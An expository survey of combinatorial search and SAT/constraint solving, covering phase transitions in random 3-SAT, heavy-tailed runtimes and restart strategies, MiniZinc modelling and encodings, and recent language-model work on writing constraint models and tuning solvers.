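If P = NP, some program finds solutions to satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. Levin's search would then do so too, because it is slower than that program by only a constant factor. Anyone could write Levin's search today without knowing the fast program. If a formula has no solution, however, the search runs forever.

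Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced most of the large factor with a fixed cost. Hutter's algorithm takes a precise definition of the problem and divides its time among three tasks. It spends 10% on working through all possible proofs, looking for any that show a program to be correct and to finish within some time bound. Another 10% goes to calculating those time bounds for the current input, and 80% to running the program with the lowest bound so far. For any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most:

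```
5 × (time bound of p) + d × (time to calculate that bound) + c
```

The constants c and d do not depend on the input. On large enough inputs, the algorithm is only about five times slower than the time bound for the best program, provided that bound is easy to calculate. It can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to check, because the proof guarantees the answer. But Hutter's estimate of c is more than 40 × 2^(L+1), where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a 1,000-bit proof, this is about 10^303 steps. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and warns that notation that hides constants can be severely misleading.

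A fully general solver is therefore possible in principle. Domain knowledge reduces the constant factor in its running time. If a person who understands the problem can supply 90 bits of the 100-bit program, Levin's search has to find only the other 10, and the factor drops from 10^30 to 1,024. Some of this knowledge can be built into the programming language. For example, planners are shorter in a language with a built-in command for greedy search.

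Levin's list of programs includes FF. If FF's code takes up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, Levin's search is guaranteed only to come within a factor of 2^800,000 of FF's running time. Because Hoffmann and Nebel wrote FF, other people can use it without that search.

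## Phase transitions and heavy-tailed running times

Worst-case theorems describe the hardest problems of each size, but a typical problem may be far easier. In the early 1990s, researchers began to look for the hard problems by experiment. They generated many random problems, varied one property at a time, and measured how much work a solver did.

### Easy, hard, easy

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor experimented with four NP-complete problems, including graph colouring and finding a round trip that visits every point of a graph once. For each problem, they looked for a number that measures how constrained an instance is, such as the average number of connections per point. Instances with a low or high value were mostly easy. The hard ones clustered around a critical value, typically where instances switch from almost always having a solution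 to almost never having one. They conjectured that every NP-complete problem has such a critical value.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque provided the standard example in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992), using random 3-SAT formulas. To make each clause, a program picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability 1/2. The researchers varied the ratio of clauses to variables and counted the steps taken by a simple DPLL solver. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* reports that the curves in this and a later study show very little computation below the critical ratio, a steep rise at it, and a quick fall above it. The peak was near 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half of the formulas had a solution. *The Asymptotic Order of the Random k-SAT Threshold* attributes much of the popularity of random k-SAT, the general version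 with k literals per clause, to these experiments.

The software company K-Dense repeated the experiment in *Random 3-SAT Phase Transition Benchmark*, using 1,120 formulas and a DPLL solver written from scratch. Half of the formulas had a solution at a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.37 with 50 variables and 4.27 with 100, and the search effort again peaked at the transition.

With few clauses per variable, a formula has many solutions, and the solver soon finds one. With many clauses per variable, most guesses lead to a contradiction after a few more decisions, so the solver can abandon them early. Near the critical ratio, solutions are rare or absent, but the solver often has to set many variables before it detects that a guess was wrong.

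Random 3-SAT formulas above the threshold are easy only compared with those near it. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, such formulas almost always require resolution proofs of exponential length. The exponent shrinks as the ratio rises, so the proofs are short enough to find for formulas of practical size.

A sharp phase transition does not always make problems hard. Random 2-SAT has its transition at one clause per variable, but a solver can decide whether any 2-SAT formula is satisfiable in linear time. Basil Vandegriend and Joseph Culberson found in 1998 that random Hamiltonian cycle problems are not hard at their transition either, although this was one of the four problems that Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor had used.

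Hard problems can also appear below the threshold. For large k, random k-SAT problems almost always have solutions up to a clause-to-variable ratio of about 2^k ln 2, but the best known polynomial-time algorithm finds them only up to about 2^k (ln k)/k, a share of that range that shrinks as k grows (Bresler and Huang, 2021, *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*).

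### An upper bound from counting

A short calculation shows that the switch in random 3-SAT can't happen much later than it does. With n variables there are 2^n assignments. A random clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With m independent clauses:

```
expected number of solutions = 2^n × (7/8)^m
                             = (2 × (7/8)^r)^n      where r = m/n
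```

The chance that a formula has at least one solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions. If 2 × (7/8)^r is below 1, both shrink to zero as n grows. This happens when

```
r > ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19
```

The true switch comes at a lower ratio because very rare formulas with an enormous number of solutions raise the average number of solutions. With 1,000 variables and a ratio of 4.5, the expected number is about 10^40, yet nearly every formula has none. A formula with one solution usually has many others, because some variables can change value without breaking any clause.

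More careful counting lowered the upper bound to 4.506 and then to 4.4898, according to *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026). The paper's own proof, checked in Lean, compares a random formula with a simpler system in which each constraint involves only one variable.

### Is there one fixed threshold?

Chvátal and Bruce Reed conjectured in 1992 that the switch settles at a fixed ratio for each clause length as n grows, and they proved this for 2-SAT. Ehud Friedgut later proved that the switch becomes sharp for every clause length, meaning that the range of ratios over which it happens narrows to zero width as n grows. His proof did not rule out that the range also drifts.

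In *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (2014), Ding, Sly and Sun proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k above some constant and determined the threshold's value. They did not say how large the constant is, but part of their argument, as written, needs k to be at least 3,269.

The case k = 3 was settled in 2026. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) reports that Gaia Carenini proved that a fixed threshold exists for every k ≥ 3, and that an OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards. Emmanuel Abbe and Andrea Montanari had shown that if the range is narrow enough, it can't keep drifting. For over 25 years, the best bound on its width had been of order n/log log n clauses. Carenini reduced this to n/log n in *The scaling window of random k-SAT*, just short of what was needed, and then closed the gap in a second paper.

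OpenAI's proof follows a different route, which for 3-SAT has four steps:

1. **Frozen variables.** Call a variable frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause destroys the last solutions of a formula only if all three of its variables are frozen at the values that make it false. If f of the n variables are frozen, the probability of this is (f/2n)^3.
2. **There are few of them.** Averaged over all numbers of clauses from 0 to 16n, the expected number of frozen variables is at most of order n^(1/3).
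3. **The breaking point hardly varies.** Suppose clauses arrive one at a time until no solution is left. The number of clauses this takes typically varies by at most about n^(5/6) between random formulas, which is small compared with n.
4. **Larger formulas do no worse.** Divide the variables into two groups, and replace each clause with a random one that lies entirely within one group. No replacement can raise the chance of a solution. The full formula can therefore tolerate about as high a ratio as the worse of the two smaller formulas. The typical breaking ratio can hardly fall as n grows, and it has an upper limit, so it converges.

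These proofs show that the threshold exists but do not give its value. Physicists had predicted about 4.267 for 3-SAT by treating a formula like a disordered magnetic material. In their model, the solutions near the threshold fall into separate clusters, and the threshold is the point beyond which no clusters are expected to remain. Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that the threshold is no higher than this prediction, which gives an upper bound of 4.26678429403 for 3-SAT. The proven lower bounds that Vorobyev lists reach only 3.52. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, derived an exact formula for the threshold, but it is still unknown whether this formula agrees with the physicists' simpler calculation for every k of at least 3.

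The physicists' calculation also led to an algorithm, survey propagation, which can find solutions to random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables at ratios around 4.2. It can't prove that a formula has no solution.

### Why the ratio fails on industrial formulas

The ratio of clauses to variables predicts difficulty only because the clauses are random. Industrial formulas describe a circuit, a program or a plan, and two with the same ratio can have very different structures.

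The delivery task shows this on a small scale. One direct translation uses a clause for each precondition and effect, two for each fact that an action leaves unchanged, and 46 per step to ensure that exactly one action happens. With the start and the goal, this makes 919 clauses on 92 variables for five steps, and 1,101 clauses on 109 variables for six. Both formulas have about 10 clauses per variable, but only the six-step formula has a solution. A random 3-SAT formula with 109 variables and 1,101 clauses would have a solution with a probability of less than 1 in 10^31.

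The pigeonhole formula becomes much harder to refute as its ratio of clauses to variables rises, whereas random formulas become easier. With n vans, the ratio is n/2 + 1/n, so it rises from 5.1 with ten vans to about 10 with twenty.

### Running the same problem twice

Running time varies between formulas, but the same solver can also take a second or a day on a single formula, depending on a few early guesses.

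Carla Gomes, Bart Selman, Henry Kautz and Nuno Crato studied this variation in the late 1990s. One of their test problems was completing a partly filled Latin square, an n × n grid in which each of n symbols must appear once in every row and column. They made a backtracking solver break ties at random and ran it many times on the same square. The median run needed one backtrack, but the average was in the thousands and kept jumping as they added more runs, because occasionally one run took longer than all the earlier ones together.

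They explained the pattern with power-law tails. If T is the running time, then for large t:

```
P(T > t) ≈ C × t^(−α)
```

The running time has an infinite mean if its tail exponent α is at most 1, and an infinite variance if α is at most 2. For several of the problems studied, the estimated α was below 1.

Suppose every run takes at least one second and P(T > t) = 1/√t, so that α = 0.5. The median is 4 seconds, but 10% of runs last more than 100 seconds and 1% last more than 10,000. If the chance of finishing in the next second were always the same, a solver with the same median would exceed 100 seconds only about three times in 100 million. The average of the power-law runs depends on the time limit. If the experimenter stops any run that reaches L seconds, the average is 2√L − 1, which is 199 seconds for a limit of 10,000 and 1,999 for a limit of a million. A real search on a finite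 problem must end, so its mean running time is finite, but it can be far too large to measure.

Hubie Chen, Gomes and Selman showed in 2001 how backtracking can produce such a tail. Suppose a solver makes i bad guesses in a row with probability proportional to p^i, and has to search b^i nodes to recover from them. Then:

```
P(T ≥ b^i) = p^i = (b^i)^(−α)      where α = log(1/p) / log b
```

With p = 1/2 and b = 4, each further mistake is half as likely but takes four times as long, which gives α = 0.5 again. The mean running time is infinite whenever p × b is at least 1.

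Gomes and colleagues later found heavy tails mainly among problems with relatively few constraints, where most runs are short but a few are extremely long. Average difficulty peaks near the critical point, where nearly all runs are long, so luck makes less difference.

### When to give up and start again

Restarts can remove a heavy tail. Suppose a run takes 1 second with probability 0.1 and 10,000 seconds otherwise. On average it takes:

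```
0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000.1 seconds
```

If the solver instead gives up after 1 second and starts again with new random choices, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. It needs ten attempts on average, or 10 seconds. The chance of needing more than a minute is 0.9^60, about 0.2%.

For any cutoff c, the expected total time is:

```
average length of a run stopped at c  /  probability of finishing by c
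```

For the tail 1/√t, the best restart cutoff is about 2.9 seconds. With that cutoff, each run lasts 2.4 seconds on average and succeeds with probability 0.41, so the expected total time is 5.8 seconds. Without restarts, the expected time is infinite. A cutoff of 100 seconds gives an expected total of 21 seconds, and with a cutoff of 1 second the solver never finishes.

In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (1998), Gomes, Selman and Kautz added random choices and restarts to a solver for planning problems written as SAT formulas. On one logistics problem, the original solver took 108 minutes, and the new version took 95 seconds on average.

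Restarts don't always help. If the chance of finishing in the next second is always the same, a restart gains nothing. If every run takes about an hour, a cutoff of 50 minutes prevents the solver from ever finishing.

Users rarely know the distribution of running times in advance. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that a fixed cutoff is best if the distribution is known, and gave a sequence of cutoffs for when it isn't:

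```
1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...
```

Each time the solver completes two runs of the same length, it tries one of twice that length. Over a long period, it therefore spends about the same total time on each length, and no length that might work has to wait too long. If the best fixed cutoff takes an expected time of L, this sequence takes at most:

```
192 × L × (log2 L + 5)
```

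Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that no other strategy that works for unknown distributions can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. The constant in the guarantee is very pessimistic. For the run that takes either 1 second or 10,000, L is 10 and the guarantee is about 16,000 seconds, which is worse than never restarting. The strategy's actual expected time, with a unit of 1 second, is about 17 seconds.

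The guarantee assumes that runs are independent, so the solver must make some choices at random. CDCL solvers keep their learned clauses when they restart, so their runs are not independent, but some have used Luby's sequence anyway. MiniSat, for example, multiplies each term by 100 and restarts after that many conflicts.

### Backdoors

A solver can finish quickly on a large formula if the formula has a small backdoor, a term Ryan Williams, Gomes and Selman introduced in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (2003). They define backdoors relative to a fast method, such as unit propagation, that solves some formulas and gives up on the rest. A set of variables is a weak backdoor if some way of setting them lets the fast method find a solution. It is a strong backdoor if, for every way of setting them, the fast method either finds a solution or proves that there is none.

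In the six-step delivery formula, the 60 action variables are a strong backdoor. Once they have values, unit propagation works out every fact from the starting state onwards, and either reaches the goal or finds a contradiction. This backdoor contains more than half of the 109 variables, so it barely narrows the search. But in a logistics formula with 6,783 variables, Williams, Gomes and Selman found a weak backdoor of only 12. Given those 12, a solver would have at most 2^12 = 4,096 combinations to try.

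The solver isn't given the 12 backdoor variables, and there are about 2 × 10^37 sets of 12 to choose from, so it relies on its heuristic to pick useful variables early. If the heuristic often picks them but sometimes misses, many runs will be short and some will be extremely long, a pattern that restarts exploit. In random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold, Yannet Interian found that backdoors contain a large share of the variables, so even a solver given the backdoor would face an exponential search.

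## Modelling languages and the effect of encoding

In constraint programming, the user states the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver searches for one. Freuder argued that this brings computing closer to true declarative programming (*In Pursuit of the Holy Grail*, 1997). He later summed up the aim as "The user states a problem; the computer solves it" (*Holy Grail Redux*, 2007).

Two correct statements of the same problem can take very different amounts of time to solve. Freuder (2017) acknowledged in *Explaining Ourselves* that an inexperienced user's description may take far too long to solve, and that a small change to it can make the problem much harder without the user knowing why.

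### A timetable in MiniZinc

A constraint problem has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can occur together. In an example from van Hoeve's *The alldifferent Constraint*, six people each have to give a one-hour speech in the same room, and each is free for only part of the day.

| Speaker | Free slots | Slots left after all-different |
|---|---|---|
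| 1. Sebastian | 3 to 6 | 6 |
| 2. Frédéric | 3 to 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 3. Jan-Georg | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 4. Krzysztof | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5. Maarten | 3 to 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 6. Luca | 1 to 6 | 1 |

MiniZinc is a widely used language for such problems. In MiniZinc, a description (which constraint programmers call a model) could be:

```
include "globals.mzn";
int: n = 6;
array[1..n] of int: earliest = [3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1];
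array[1..n] of int: latest   = [6, 4, 5, 4, 4, 6];
array[1..n] of var 1..n: slot;

constraint forall(i in 1..n)
  (earliest[i] <= slot[i] /\ slot[i] <= latest[i]);
constraint forall(i, j in 1..n where i < j)
  (slot[i] != slot[j]);

solve satisfy;
```

The last constraint produces 15 inequalities, one for each pair of speakers. Two of the 1,152 ways to give everyone a free slot satisfy all 15.

A constraint solver alternates between guessing and propagating. Propagation deletes values that the constraints rule out until no more can be deleted. An inequality between two speakers deletes nothing until one of them has a single slot left. Every speaker here starts with at least two slots, so the solver has to guess.

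Three changes to the model help.

**One all-different constraint.** The user can replace the 15 inequalities with a single line:

```
constraint all_different(slot);
```

This is a global constraint, which can cover any number of variables and has its own propagation algorithm. Frédéric and Maarten need slots 3 and 4 between them, so the algorithm deletes those slots for everyone else. That leaves Krzysztof with slot 2, which leaves Jan-Georg with 5, Sebastian with 6 and Luca with 1. The solver only has to guess the order of Frédéric and Maarten.

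**A redundant constraint.** Six speakers in six different slots must fill every slot. The model already implies this, but stating it helps a solver that has only the separate inequalities:

```
constraint forall(t in 1..n)(exists(i in 1..n)(slot[i] = t));
```

Only Luca can take slot 1. Sebastian is then the only person left for slot 6, Jan-Georg for slot 5 and Krzysztof for slot 2. This is the same result as with all-different.

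**A symmetry-breaking constraint.** Frédéric and Maarten are free at the same times, so swapping them turns one solution into the other. The user can rule out one of the two:

```
constraint slot[2] < slot[5];
```

With this constraint and all-different, the solver finishes without guessing. Unlike the other two changes, this one removes a solution, but it never removes the last one. Anyone who uses the model to check answers may therefore reject valid ones. MiniZinc (2018) had to correct the results of its annual solver competition because the checker had applied such constraints and rejected valid solutions. It had wrongly marked two solvers as failing 24 problems each.

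### Eleven packages and ten vans

All-different also makes the pigeonhole problem easy to solve, whereas SAT solvers that rely on resolution need exponentially many steps. Suppose again that eleven packages must go into ten vans, one per van. With separate inequalities and no learning, a constraint solver detects a contradiction only after placing nine packages, and it reaches 10 × 9 × … × 2 = 3,628,800 dead ends before establishing that there is no solution.

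The algorithm for all-different treats the problem as a graph. It connects each package to every van that the package could go in, then finds the largest matching, which is the largest set of connections in which no two share a package or a van. A solution would be a matching with eleven connections. Each connection needs its own van and there are only ten vans, so the largest matching has ten connections, and the solver reports that there is no solution before making any guess. Finding a largest matching takes polynomial time.

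This works for every all-different constraint because of a theorem by Philip Hall, which implies that a solution exists unless some group of variables has fewer possible values between them than variables. The matching algorithm can also identify connections that belong to no complete matching, and the solver deletes those values.

A solver can recover most of this reasoning from well-chosen simple constraints. *Decompositions of All Different, Global Cardinality and Related Constraints (2009)* replaces all-different with constraints that count how many variables fall within each range of values. In the timetable, the range from 3 to 4 has room for two speakers, and Frédéric and Maarten fill it. The counting constraints are slightly weaker than matching because they ignore gaps in a domain. If three variables can each be 1 or 3, the counting constraints do not detect the contradiction, because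 the range from 1 to 3 contains three values.

### Measured effects

The stronger propagation can be well worth the extra computation. *The Difference All-Difference Makes* (Stergiou and Walsh, 1999) used all-different to complete Latin squares, the kind of problem on which Gomes and colleagues had seen heavy-tailed running times. It solved almost all the benchmark squares up to 25 × 25 with only a few branches of search. But separate inequalities are sometimes good enough. Van Hoeve notes that they work well for placing up to about 200 queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

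Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) measured many such changes with one solver in *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*. They gave a language model correct constraint models of eight standard problems, had it propose 100 rewritten versions per run, and timed the selected version on new instances. They did 30 runs for each problem.

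| Problem | Runs that gave a faster model | Best speed-up | Most common change in the faster models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning aircraft to flights | 30 | 11.5 times | True-or-false variables for possible connections |
| Loading containers on a ship | 29 | 11.8 times | New constraints to keep each pair from overlapping |
| Ordering cars on a production line | 29 | 5.8 times | A true-or-false variable for each type of car and position |
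| Error-correcting codes | 24 | 3.0 times | Symmetry breaking |
| Balancing a curriculum | 13 | 3.9 times | Tighter domains worked out from prerequisites |
| Scheduling groups of golfers | 9 | 1.7 times | Symmetry breaking |
| Covering arrays (sets of test cases) | 8 | 250.7 times | Symmetry breaking |
| Balanced block designs | 2 | 1.2 times | An equivalent description of the matrix |

The speed-ups depend partly on how good the original models were. The largest also involved setting part of the solution in advance, which rules out some valid solutions and could rule out all of them on another instance.

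Symmetry breaking can also backfire. For the block designs, 79% of the proposals added constraints that ordered the columns of a matrix. Some of these matrices had thousands of columns, and the extra propagation may have taken more time than it saved. Only 19 of 3,000 proposals finished the training instances with valid solutions.

### One model for many solvers

A MiniZinc user can write a model before choosing a solver. The compiler combines the model with the data for one instance and translates them into a simpler language, FlatZinc. It uses the chosen solver's own definitions of the global constraints (MiniZinc, 2026). If the solver has an algorithm for all-different, it can receive the constraint whole. Otherwise, it receives simpler constraints, which may be no better than the 15 inequalities. The same line of MiniZinc can therefore help one solver far more than another.

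Essence is more abstract, because a variable can be a whole set, function or partition. For the golfers, a user can declare that each week's groups partition the players, without numbering the groups or deciding how to represent them. A program called Conjure makes those decisions and produces an ordinary constraint model. Another program, Savile Row, improves the model using fixed rules and translates it for a solver.

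### Encoding values as clauses

A SAT solver accepts only true-or-false variables, so a translator has to encode every number. There are three standard ways to encode a variable x with values from 1 to 10:

| | Direct | Order | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of each SAT variable | x = v | x ≤ v | one binary digit of x − 1 |
| Number of SAT variables | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Clauses that ensure x has one valid value | 46 | 8 | 2 |
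| "x is not 7" | 1 clause with 1 literal | 1 clause with 2 literals | 1 clause with 3 literals |
| "x is at most 5" | 5 clauses | 1 clause | 3 clauses |

The direct encoding suits constraints about particular values, such as all-different, and the order encoding suits comparisons. The logarithmic encoding is by far the smallest for large domains, needing 10 variables for 1,000 values where the direct encoding needs 1,000. But unit propagation usually deduces less with it. For example, ruling out the value 7 does not fix any of the binary digits, so the solver can't yet use that fact in other constraints.

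### Planning as satisfiability

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed solving planning problems with SAT solvers. Their method encodes the question "Is there a plan with k steps?" as clauses and increases k until the answer is yes. For the delivery task, the first formula with a solution is for six steps and has 109 variables and 1,101 clauses.

Of those clauses, 600 state what each action leaves unchanged. A better encoding lists the possible causes of each change, much like Reiter's successor-state axioms. One such clause is "if the package was not in the truck and now is, a load happened". Each of the seven facts needs two clauses per step, one for becoming true and one for becoming false, so 84 clauses replace the 600 and the total falls to 585.

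This encoding also allows several actions in one step, which the original clauses rule out. If driving to B must leave the package where it is, nobody can load it during the same step. How much this matters depends on which combinations the encoding permits. For ten packages, the numbers are:

| Actions allowed in the same step | Steps needed | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 24 | 2,611 |
| Any set that works in every order | 6 | 685 |
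| Any set that works in at least one order | 4 | 471 |

With the second rule, the truck loads all ten packages in one step, so the solver no longer has to consider the loading order. The third rule also lets the truck load and leave in the same step. Jussi Rintanen, Keijo Heljanko and Ilkka Niemelä developed compact encodings for this third rule in the 2000s. The drawback of both rules is that a plan with the fewest steps may not have the fewest actions.

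Kautz and Selman reported in 1996 that a local-search SAT solver with suitable encodings solved hard planning problems many times faster than the best planners of the time. Their planner SATPLAN won the optimal track of the planning competition in 2004 and shared first place in 2006. In that track, an optimal plan was one with the fewest steps.

### Writing clauses only when needed

Translating a problem into clauses loses the propagation algorithm for all-different, while a traditional constraint solver lacks clause learning. Lazy clause generation, which Olga Ohrimenko, Peter Stuckey and Michael Codish introduced in 2007, combines propagation algorithms with clause learning. Whenever a propagation algorithm makes a deduction, it also produces a clause that explains the deduction.

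Suppose x, y and z must all be different and have values from 1 to 10. If the solver has guessed that x and y are at most 2, all-different implies that z is at least 3. The explanation is:

```
not (x ≤ 2), or not (y ≤ 2), or not (z ≤ 2)
```

If this leads to a conflict, the solver can resolve the explanations with each other and learn a new clause, as a CDCL solver does. The solver writes only the explanations it uses. Writing them all in advance would be infeasible for a large problem, because there is one for every group of k + 1 variables and every range of k values.

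Google's CP-SAT, part of its OR-Tools package, is a lazy-clause-generation solver (Bleukx and Bierlee, *PB26 competition solver submission*). It has dominated the MiniZinc Challenge, the competition for such solvers. In 2023, OR-Tools won the categories for fixed search order, free choice of search and parallel processing (MiniZinc, 2023). CP-SAT won the first two again in 2024 (MiniZinc, 2024) and the fixed-order category in 2025 (MiniZinc, 2025).

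In 2026 it won four of the five categories, and its local-search version came second in the fifth (MiniZinc, 2026). PicatSAT, which translates the whole problem into clauses and mainly uses the logarithmic encoding, came second in two. Some strong solvers, such as the commercial solver Gurobi, cannot win medals because the organisers enter them.

The competition also uses models that experts have already improved. Of the 20 problems in 2026, 18 used global constraints and six had redundant or symmetry-breaking constraints. In the fixed-order category, the solver must follow the search order the modeller wrote.

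### Replacing the modeller

Language models can now write many constraint models from a description in English. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025), in *DCP-Bench-Open*, tested this on 164 problems, mostly from textbooks and public collections. With one attempt per problem, the best result was 57% in MiniZinc and 75% with OR-Tools in Python, probably because the training data contains much more Python than MiniZinc. GPT-5.1 reached 91% with CPMpy, a higher-level Python library, when allowed to generate ten versions, pick the most common answer and then check its own work.

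A model that solves one instance may still be wrong for the domain. On 23 problems with several sets of data, GPT-5.1 solved the instance it had seen in 78% of cases, but every instance of a problem in only 61%. A typical mistake was hard-coding the example's size in the model.

Later systems did better by testing what they wrote. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write three versions of each model, write separate programs to check the answers, and vote. It got 86% of 100 problems right in MiniZinc. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for running code and about a page of advice, and it solved all 101 problems in an earlier version of the *DCP-Bench-Open* collection in all three runs.

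But Szeider first had to clarify 31 of the problem descriptions and correct 19 of the reference models. One description didn't specify whether to round distances, which can change the best route. Ten of the faulty reference models contained symmetry-breaking constraints that rejected correct answers. The perfect score therefore shows that a language model can write a correct model of a familiar problem once someone has stated the problem precisely.

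Familiarity may matter too. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, rewrote eleven well-known problems, for example by turning Sudoku into a puzzle about queens in different clothes. GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each had one attempt and no tools. Claude modelled all eleven correctly in their original form and eight in the new settings. When the descriptions also contained distractions, no language model got more than five right. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because some distractions asked for something to be maximised, which a careful human could have taken as part of the problem. All three language models are also well behind current ones.

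A correct model must also be fast to solve. Savile Row can apply only the improvements that people have programmed into it, while a language model can propose any change. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite models of 15 optimisation problems. Within a minute, the rewritten model led to a better solution than the original in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons and a worse one in 281. Voboril and Szeider had left symmetry-breaking constraints out of the originals, so the gains on an expert's models would probably be smaller.

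Testing the proposals mattered more than the language model's reasoning about them. A single untested proposal improved 64 of 150 comparisons. Picking the best of five independent proposals improved 101, about the same as the full system, which diagnosed and repaired its own models and averaged 103.

The tests also caught a plausible mistake. The language model had removed a constraint because every optimal solution would satisfy it anyway, but the solver ran out of time and returned a solution that was not optimal, with the wrong total. The program detected the error by putting this solution back into the original model. The method needs that original model and a few sample instances for timing, and a person had to supply both.

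## Fitting the solver to the workload

A modeller can rewrite a problem to suit a solver, but developers can also fit the solver to the problem. They can pick from existing solvers, adjust one solver's settings, rewrite part of its code, or write a new solver for a single kind of problem. Most of the evidence on these approaches comes from satisfiability, where all solvers read the same format and small programs can check their answers.

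### Choosing a solver for each formula

The SAT Competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. A lower score is better. In this invented example, the limit is 5,000 seconds and a dash means that the solver ran out of time.

| | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 | PAR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 10 | 4,000 | – | 4,670 |
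| Solver B | – | 20 | 4,900 | 4,973 |
| Ideal chooser | 10 | 20 | 4,900 | 1,643 |

Solver A has the better average, but always using it wastes a lot of time on formula 2 and leaves formula 3 unsolved. An ideal selector would pick the faster solver for each formula in advance, but nobody can build one because the only sure way to find out how long a solver takes is to run it.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe a program that predicts the time instead. Its developers ran every candidate solver on a set of training formulas and computed features of each formula, such as its number of clauses. For each solver, they then fitted an equation:

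```
log(predicted time) = w1 × f1 + w2 × f2 + ... + wd × fd
```

The f's are features and products of two features. The weights w minimise the squared errors on the training formulas, plus a small penalty for large weights. The logarithm matters because running times vary so widely. With it, predicting 2 seconds when the actual time is 1 second counts as the same error as predicting 2,000 seconds when the actual time is 1,000.

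Given a new formula, SATzilla works in three steps:

1. It runs two solvers for a short fixed time each, which is enough for the easiest formulas.
2. It computes the features. If this takes too long, it switches to a backup solver that the developers chose in advance.
3. It predicts the running time of each main solver and runs the one with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

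SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants. It required no information about what any formula represented, but Xu and colleagues note that an expert generally has to decide which features to measure. Nikolić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, proposed a simpler method that finds the training formulas most similar to the new one and picks a solver based on how solvers performed on them.

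The best single solver still solves fewer formulas than an ideal chooser would. In the 2025 competition, according to Codel and colleagues, the overall winner solved 327 of 400 formulas, 173 satisfiable and 154 unsatisfiable. CaDiCaL solved 161 unsatisfiable ones. An ideal chooser with these two solvers would have solved at least 334 formulas, and one with all 26 entrants could have solved more.

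The gap is also visible across kinds of formula. Green and colleagues compared the four overall winners from 2023 to 2026 on 189 families, which are groups of formulas with the same origin. The 2024 version of Kissat was best on the largest share of families, but that share was only 32%. The 2026 winner was best on 21%.

### From settings to code

A developer can also keep one solver and tune its settings for a family of formulas. A tuning program such as SMAC3 tries a combination of settings on training formulas, uses the results so far to pick the next promising combination, and finally tests the best one on other formulas. On the Zamkeller formulas, tuned Kissat beat every other solver that Sun and colleagues compared. But a tuning program can only change settings that the solver already has.

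Language models can change the solver's code itself. Kissat's code is too long and tangled for DeepSeek-V3, the model Sun and colleagues used, so they wrote a simpler solver with seven replaceable functions. Their system, AutoModSAT, prompts the model for new versions of these functions and keeps those that reduce the PAR-2 score on a given set of formulas. It made 50 requests per set, and SMAC3 had the same number of trials.

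One of the new functions decides when to restart. It uses Glucose's measure of a learned clause, the number of decision levels involved, and compares a short-term average of this number with a long-term one:

| Short-term average ÷ long-term average | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | Restart completely |
| Between 1.0 and 1.2 | Restart partially |
| Below 1.0 | Undo as little as possible |

The rule makes sense because a high ratio means recent conflicts have been unusually complicated. Nobody has explained why the threshold should be 1.2, and Sun and colleagues warn that such constants are simply what the model produced.

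Across 11 sets of formulas, AutoModSAT improved the PAR-2 score by more than 40% over the simple solver it started from, and by about 30% over a tuned version of that solver. It beat the tuned versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL on eight of the sets. It lost badly on Zamkeller because the two simplification settings that mattered most there were outside the seven functions the model could rewrite, and it remained far behind even when the researchers switched those settings off by hand. The choice of what the model may rewrite therefore also limits performance. An earlier system, Sun and colleagues' *AutoSAT*, beat Kissat and its tuned versions on only 4 of 19 sets.

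*DaSAThco* (2025) combines these methods. A language model writes settings for different types of problem, and a learned selector chooses among them for each new formula.

### Rewriting a champion

The same approach can improve a solver for general use. The overall winner in 2025, AE-Kissat-MAB, started as a version of Kissat that chooses between two ways of picking the next variable. It does this with a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly between options by tracking how well each has worked. In *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewrote this version with three language models, using DeepSeek-R1 to analyse strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 to propose new ones and Claude 3.7 to write the code. They mainly changed the function that runs the bandit at each restart.

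The new solver's gain came entirely from satisfiable formulas. It solved ten more of these than the runner-up, a version of Kissat, and its PAR-2 score on them was about half as high (lower is better). On unsatisfiable formulas, it solved four fewer and did not reach the top three.

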